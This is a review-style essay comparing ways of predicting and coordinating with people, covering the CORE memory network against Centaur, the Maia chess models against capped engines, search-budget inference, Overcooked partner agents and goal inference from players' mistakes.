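A program first converts the text into phonemes, the sounds of speech, and CORE represents each one as a list of 128 numbers. CORE then updates its memory, a grid of numbers called H. From the current input, x, it computes a key, k, that determines where in the grid the new information goes. It also computes forgetting factors, α, and learning rates, β, which all lie between 0 and 1. Before storing anything, CORE lets the old contents fade and checks what they predict for this key. The part of the input that the memory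 failed to predict is

$$v_t=x_t-H_{t-1}\,\text{diag}(\alpha_t)\,k_t$$

and CORE adds this prediction error to the faded memory:

$$H_t=H_{t-1}\,\text{diag}(\alpha_t)+\text{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_tk_t^{T}$$

The notation "diag" means that every feature has its own forgetting factor and learning rate.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the memory holds one number for each of two slot machines, 50 for the left and 30 for the right. The forgetting factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The left machine now pays 70. The stored values first fade to 45 and 27, so the prediction for the left machine is 45 and the error is 25. CORE adds half of the error to the left value, which becomes 57.5. The right value stays at 27. If the left machine had paid 45, CORE would have added nothing. With a forgetting factor of 1, this would be the Q-learning update, except that CORE recalculates its learning rates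 with every phoneme.

To read from the memory, CORE computes a query, $q_t$, and retrieves $y_t=H_tq_t$. Stored information contributes more to the result if its key resembles the query. CORE adds the result to the input and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own memories. After six layers, CORE gives each button a probability.

Each layer of CORE has four grids of 32 by 32 numbers, so the whole memory holds 24,576 numbers however long the session is. A transformer's memory grows with the text. A transformer with the same width and number of layers would store 1,536 numbers per token in its keys and values, so it would pass CORE's total after 16 tokens.

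### How much the human-like parts contribute

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments and tested it on other sessions. They also trained a transformer and four versions of CORE, each with one part changed. The table gives the total negative log-likelihood on the test choices.

| Model | Total | Per choice | Increase over CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 | – |
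| Stores whole inputs instead of prediction errors | 266,995 | 0.45 | 4,423 |
| Processes word fragments instead of phonemes | 269,586 | 0.45 | 7,014 |
| No forgetting | 276,055 | 0.46 | 13,483 |
| Transformer | 329,043 | 0.55 | 66,471 |
| One layer instead of six | 361,488 | 0.60 | 98,916 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 | 126,579 |

CORE beat the transformer in all 62 studies that the experiments came from. Removing forgetting reduced its lead by about a fifth. Removing five of the six layers reduced it much more, but those layers increase what the network can compute rather than imposing a human limit. They also contain more than two-thirds of its parameters.

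Even without forgetting, CORE predicted behaviour much better than the transformer. Its fixed memory size might explain this, since it is also a human-like limit, but Binz and Schulz didn't vary it. They could test this by enlarging the grids and keeping the rest of the network as similar as possible. Worse predictions would mean that the small memory helps, while better ones would mean that it makes predictions worse and CORE's other parts make up for it.

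The transformer may also have learned poorly. A small transformer has to learn from the training data which parts of a long transcript matter, and with more data it might catch up with CORE. The transformer's use of word fragments explains only a small part of the gap. The gain from phonemes may not be related to speech, since CORE needs far fewer parameters to represent a few dozen sounds than thousands of word fragments, and ordinary letters might work as well. Binz and Schulz trained CORE from only one set of random starting weights, so the size of the smaller differences is uncertain.

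It is also debatable whether CORE's forgetting is a limit. In the first layer, information fades to 37% of its strength within eight phonemes at least half of the time. In the fourth layer, this typically takes 43 phonemes, or roughly ten words. But how fast CORE forgets depends on the text. In experiments made up of separate games, it generally forgot faster when a new game began, and in the feature with the strongest effect, the fading time fell by 80%. Binz and Schulz compare this to a theory that people reset their model of events when a new event starts.

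A player who knows that the machines have changed has good reason to discard the old payouts, however good their memory is. CORE's forgetting therefore resembles Ben's deliberate discounting at least as much as Ada's failing memory. When Binz and Schulz removed forgetting, the effects that disappeared mostly depended on the current trial or context, which fits this interpretation. Without forgetting, old information stays in the small memory until something overwrites it, and can interfere with new information. Adding a forgetting gate might bring a smaller gain in a transformer that stores every token separately.

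### Why Centaur did so badly

CORE's lead over Centaur is little evidence that human-like limits improve prediction. Binz and Schulz had one AI system rewrite all the transcripts and another check them, and they used new markers around people's responses. They describe fitting CORE and its variants but don't mention refitting Centaur. Centaur was therefore predicting choices from transcripts in an unfamiliar format, and many of the experiments were new to it. CORE had been trained on this format and on data from other people in the same experiments.

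The one-layer version of CORE also had a better total score than Centaur, even though it reproduced only 22 of the 67 known effects, so outscoring Centaur was a weak test. Centaur still predicted better than the full CORE in 15 of the 62 studies. A fair comparison would fine-tune Centaur's adapters on the new training transcripts, then test both models on familiar experiments and on some that neither had trained on.

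### Effects that CORE misses

The full version of CORE reproduced most of the 67 effects, but its success varied between kinds of experiment.

| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Gambles and delayed rewards | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 |

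The planning failures occurred in the two-step task. In a common version, players choose a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet and occasionally to another, and then look for treasure. Suppose a ship makes an unusual trip and the player finds treasure. Someone who just repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while someone who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. In one of three two-step experiments, CORE's choices didn't show the signs of planning that people's did. People also planned more when the instructions were more intuitive, but CORE didn't.

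Binz and Schulz point out that CORE has no mechanism for planning. It also has no knowledge from outside the experiments, which may be why it did worst on language and social judgment. For example, it couldn't reliably tell ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones. To fix these problems, CORE would need the ability to plan and more experience, rather than a tighter limit.

Some of CORE's other failures concerned learning. People who have to sort things by two different rules learn better if they practise one rule at a time. CORE reproduced none of the three effects of this kind, so its fading memory isn't enough to produce the human pattern. In another experiment, CORE improved with practice in a condition where people didn't.

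CORE had trained on data from the experiments that produced these effects. Binz and Schulz held out sessions but no whole experiments, so they haven't tested whether a human-like limit helps a model predict behaviour in new situations.

### Does good prediction explain anything?

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, welcome Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur does not contribute to a theory of the mind. Bowers compares a person and Centaur to an analogue and a digital clock. The clocks can show the same time, but taking one apart won't reveal how the other works.

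*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. Centaur could learn to predict either pattern if it were in the training data. Orr and colleagues therefore call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, whereas the participants may have seen pictures or had to respond under time pressure. Nobody had given people the text version to check whether they would make the same choices.

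Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether other language models could match Centaur on the two-step task. They gave the models information about the task's structure but didn't train them on the task. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's fit is therefore weak evidence about how people make these choices.

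The Centaur team's best answer is an example in which they used the model to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated good or bad. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert only in a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit plus a penalty for adjustable settings, so lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, which suggested that the rule left some of people's choices unexplained.

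The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. For example, if only the best expert likes product A and the two least reliable experts like product B, the rule always favours B, but some people choose A. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model scored 71.7. They revised and scored it on the same choices, which may slightly overstate how well it did. Even so, Centaur, an unconstrained model, helped them find a simple rule that people could plausibly follow and that predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

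In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories of choice from experiments that each used Centaur to simulate the choices of 25 participants. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments and reports that they can generalise to people. This supports using Centaur as a source of ideas, since a theory that fits only the simulation should fail with real participants.

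Oh and Gobet take a similar position on their own models. They say the models are not theories of cognition, because they don't specify how a person makes a choice. The models can show where a theory predicts worse than it could, and so where it needs work.

CORE is closer to a theory, because it rules some things out. Its forgetting factors can't exceed 1, so a stored association can't strengthen until CORE writes to the memory again. But its queries change with the context, and later layers can amplify what remains, so CORE as a whole might still learn to behave as if a memory had grown stronger. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that although CORE's principles are interpretable, its computations aren't, and that they have no theory of how it computes its keys, learning rates and forgetting factors.

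## Chess and shared tasks: predicting people and working with them

Planning matters on almost every move in chess, and CORE has no mechanism for it. People have played more than a billion games on the website Lichess alone. Researchers have tried to predict a player's next move by capping how far an engine (a chess program) looks ahead, by training a network on games between people, and by estimating from players' moves how much they searched.

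### Capping a strong engine

A traditional chess engine such as Stockfish chooses a move by searching through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. Chess websites usually make an engine beatable by capping its depth, the number of moves it looks ahead, counting both sides' moves. The cap resembles a human limit, since nobody can search as far as an uncapped engine.

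In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a capped engine chooses the same moves as people. They sorted Lichess games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is 1525), and took about 500,000 positions from each group. A model scored a point when it picked the move the person had played. The researchers excluded opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The test therefore leaves out many of the decisions on which limited time should matter most.

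Versions of Stockfish limited to looking between 1 and 15 moves ahead matched between 33% and 41% of players' moves. Looking one move ahead gave better predictions than looking five ahead, and looking 15 ahead gave the best. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. The strongest version is therefore the best choice for predicting even a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than that player.

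A chess engine weakened by limiting how many moves ahead it looks can lose as often as a person and still make different mistakes. If each side has 30 legal moves, a simple engine that looks two moves ahead checks all 900 combinations of a move and a reply, so it never overlooks a bishop in the far corner that is about to take its queen. People do, because they consider only a few moves and may not look at that corner. But a person may also see a checkmate five moves ahead, which is too far for the engine to find, if the pattern is familiar or each move leaves the opponent only one reply.

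### Training on human games

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Versions saved early in training play badly, so they are another way to get a weak engine. The best version matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version was much better at predicting one level of player than another.

The researchers then trained the same type of network on human games. They trained nine versions of this model, called Maia, each on 12 million games between players in one rating group. Each version learned to predict the player's move, whether or not it was good, and used no search.

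| Model | Rating group it matched best | Moves matched in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, late version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

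Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the skill level it had trained on. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes, although nothing in its design imitates a human limit. It learned the mistakes from examples, which supports the argument that a flexible model with enough human data doesn't need built-in limits. When the researchers added a short search, Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search favours good moves over the moves people are likely to play.

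Later models have gradually raised the score. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. Allie (2025) treats a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the newest model. The table shows how these models did on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

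| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, large version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Part of Maia-3's advantage comes from its representation. The network keeps a separate code for each of the 64 squares, and an extra term in its attention formula lets it learn which squares matter to each other in a given position, such as those a rook's move apart. The small version predicted human moves significantly less well with simpler ways of encoding position. The representation suits the geometry of the board and doesn't imitate a human limit. Monroe and colleagues trained the same design on games that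 Leela had played against itself, which made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. A better representation can improve either play or the prediction of people, depending on whose moves the network learns from.

The best score also depends on what a researcher wants to predict. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) predicts individual players from a few games by first finding which already modelled players they resemble. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 world champions and added a limited search. The search lowered the share of moves matched but brought the model's overall style closer to the champions'.

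### Estimating how much players search

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, didn't fix a cap in advance. They treated the amount of search as unknown and estimated it from people's moves. Their model averages over the possible amounts:

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

Here s is the position, a is a move, and b is a budget, the number of steps a player searches before moving. A group of players uses budget b with probability p(b), and a search stopped after b steps leads to move a with probability $\pi_b$.

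Suppose a player can take a pawn, but doing so loses a knight four moves later. A short search leads to taking the pawn 90% of the time, and a long one 10%. If weak players use the short search on 80% of moves, the model predicts that 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them will take the pawn. If strong players use it on 30% of moves, the figure is 34%. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, using how often each group falls for such traps to estimate how often it uses the short search.

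The usual alternative assumes that people know what each move is worth but choose with some randomness. That model would predict the same number of mistakes if capturing the pawn lost the knight immediately rather than later, because the loss is the same and the model doesn't account for how hard a trap is to see.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents in mazes. It predicted 44% of the agents' next steps, compared with 20% for a model with adjustable randomness. This test favoured the method because the agents searched exactly as it assumes. They then tested it on real chess games. A small network trained on about 6 million human moves predicted 42.06% of moves by itself and 43.64% with a 100-step search. Estimating a separate range of search budgets for each rating group raised this to 44.17%. Adding search therefore improved accuracy by about 1.6 percentage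 points, and estimating the budgets added about 0.5.

The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which suggests that they reflect how much people think. But the method doesn't always improve prediction. Jacob and colleagues also used it on a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. Here the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A model without this reasoning was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 84.0% when budgets were estimated by the players' skill and 82.7% when they were estimated by the difficulty of the colours.

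Search made Maia's predictions worse but improved those of Jacob and colleagues' network. One likely reason is that their formula keeps the final choice close to what the human-trained network predicted. Their network had also learned from far less data than Maia, so search had more room to improve its predictions. Allie, which already predicted well without search, gained only 0.2 points from it. This is consistent with limited search mainly making up for scarce data, though the three teams used different games and kinds of search.

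### Partners in a kitchen

A model that predicts people may also help an agent work with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked whether any model of people makes an agent a better partner. An opponent's unexpected mistake in chess only helps the agent, but a partner's unexpected mistake in a shared task can ruin the agent's plan. For example, an agent may choose a route that gives both partners a reward of 8 if the other also chooses well, but if the other unexpectedly chooses badly, both receive 1.

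The researchers built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, some so narrow that the cooks get in each other's way. One kind of agent learned by playing with copies of itself, and another by playing in a small group of agents that trained together. A third practised mainly with a network that imitated people. This network learned from about half of the 12 to 17 recorded games between people in each kitchen, and had no added limit on memory or planning.

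Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over the copy-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the group-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens its teams also outscored pairs of people. But the researchers had removed 41 games, mostly ones in which people didn't try to cooperate. With those games included, the lead over the copy-trained agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

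Better prediction seems to explain some of this lead. Agents trained without human data predicted people's actions poorly because they expected a partner like themselves. In one kitchen, the agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model learned to use both pots. In two other kitchens, the human model itself predicted very poorly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the agent trained with it did less well there.

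They considered another explanation, that the human model was simply an unpredictable partner, from which the agent learned to cope with anything. They thought this unlikely, but later work made it more plausible.

### Good partners without human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions, which ranged from cooks that acted at random to experts. In a test with 114 people, teams that included this agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a human model as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. People also preferred the new agent, though their preference for it over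 the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

The study replicated the earlier finding that agents trained with a human model do better than agents trained only with copies of themselves. But agents trained with the human model delivered no more soups than agents trained in a group of 32. The human model was weak, based on half of five recorded games per kitchen, so more human data might have changed the result.

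When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent without the unskilled partners (the early and middle versions), its deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and its teams with real people also did significantly worse. A half-trained network doesn't make mistakes for the same reasons as a person, but practising with partners that make many kinds of mistakes can still prepare an agent for human ones, even if none of those partners is an accurate model of a person.

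Other researchers have since varied the practice partners in other ways. In one kitchen, the agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) was the only one whose average score with 25 people was higher than the average with an expert human partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that the benefits of practice with varied, imperfect partners also carried over to play with 40 people.

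An agent that practises only with partners pursuing the game's official goal can miss preferences that matter to people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which spoiled the soup. Its practice partners had differed in skill and habits, but none had preferred tomatoes.

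In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners in training. They also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which depends partly on what the partner does. When tested with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, the agent had a higher average score than five rival agents, most of which had trained in those kitchens.

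The agent predicted people's movements better than chance and scored higher with people it predicted well. But skilled players score more, and Zhang and colleagues think they are also easier to predict, so this doesn't show that prediction raised the score. Tests with other artificial partners give stronger evidence, because removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the same comparison with people.

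### Inferring a goal from a mistake

A partner may also need to work out someone's goal. This is hardest when that person makes a mistake, because their actions may then point to the wrong goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of several coloured gems. Each key opens one door.

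Suppose two keys lie near the entrance, the yellow gem is behind one door, and the blue gem is behind two. A player who wants the blue gem takes only one key because they haven't noticed the second door. When they see that door, they turn back for the other key. An assistant watching them starts by assigning equal probabilities to the player wanting each gem.

If the assistant assumes perfect planning apart from a 5% chance of a slip, it expects someone who wants blue to leave the second key behind only 5% of the time, and someone who wants yellow to do so 95% of the time. An assistant that allows for limited planning might expect someone who wants blue to leave the key behind 50% of the time. Suppose both assistants expect someone who wants blue to turn back later 95% of the time, and someone who wants yellow to do so 5% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each gem, then dividing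 each product by the sum of both products, gives the following results.

| What the player has done | Probability of blue, assuming near-perfect planning | Probability of blue, assuming limited planning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the second key behind | 5% | 34% |
| Turned back to fetch it | 50% | 91% |

The first assistant would have confidently led the player to the wrong gem, and it was still undecided after the player turned back. The second was unsure at first, then recognised the player's goal from how the player corrected the mistake.

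Tan and colleagues' model makes the same kind of inference using a working planner. It assumes that a player searches a limited number of positions, follows the best partial plan found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The model compares many combinations of goal and plan with what the player does. It can identify the player's goal even when the player has wasted a key and can no longer reach it.

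The researchers showed eight people ten recorded routes, six of them with mistakes or failures, and asked which gem the player wanted. The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a rival model that assumed good planning with random slips. The sample was small, and the result shows that the model's inferences resemble those of human observers, not that they are correct. In a separate test on routes by five people, the model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time when three-quarters of the route was complete.

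### When the assumed limit is wrong

Tan and colleagues used the same model to test what happens when an observer misjudges how much someone plans. The model assumed that players searched about 38 positions on average. When simulated players of the gem game searched that much, it ranked the right gem first in 73% of cases by the same stage. Accuracy fell to 53% when they searched only about 8 positions, though part of the drop came from their more erratic behaviour, which would be hard for any observer to interpret. When the players planned perfectly, accuracy was 80%, so underestimating their planning did little harm.

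Assuming the wrong kind of limit can cause larger errors than assuming the right kind at the wrong strength. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared ways of inferring what someone wants from imperfect choices. For example, treating a short-sighted person's mistakes as random noise made the inferences far worse. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality with the wrong strength was still much better than assuming noise. The capped chess engines have a similar problem, since changing their search depth changes how well they play without making their mistakes more human.

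An agent that relies heavily on its model of a partner can also do badly when that model is only slightly wrong. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that calculated its best actions from a prediction of everything its partner would do. It worked well with an exact model of a simulated partner, but much worse with a model trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. Neither the planner nor its partner acted randomly, so when a wrong prediction led them into a loop, they often stayed in it for the rest of the game.
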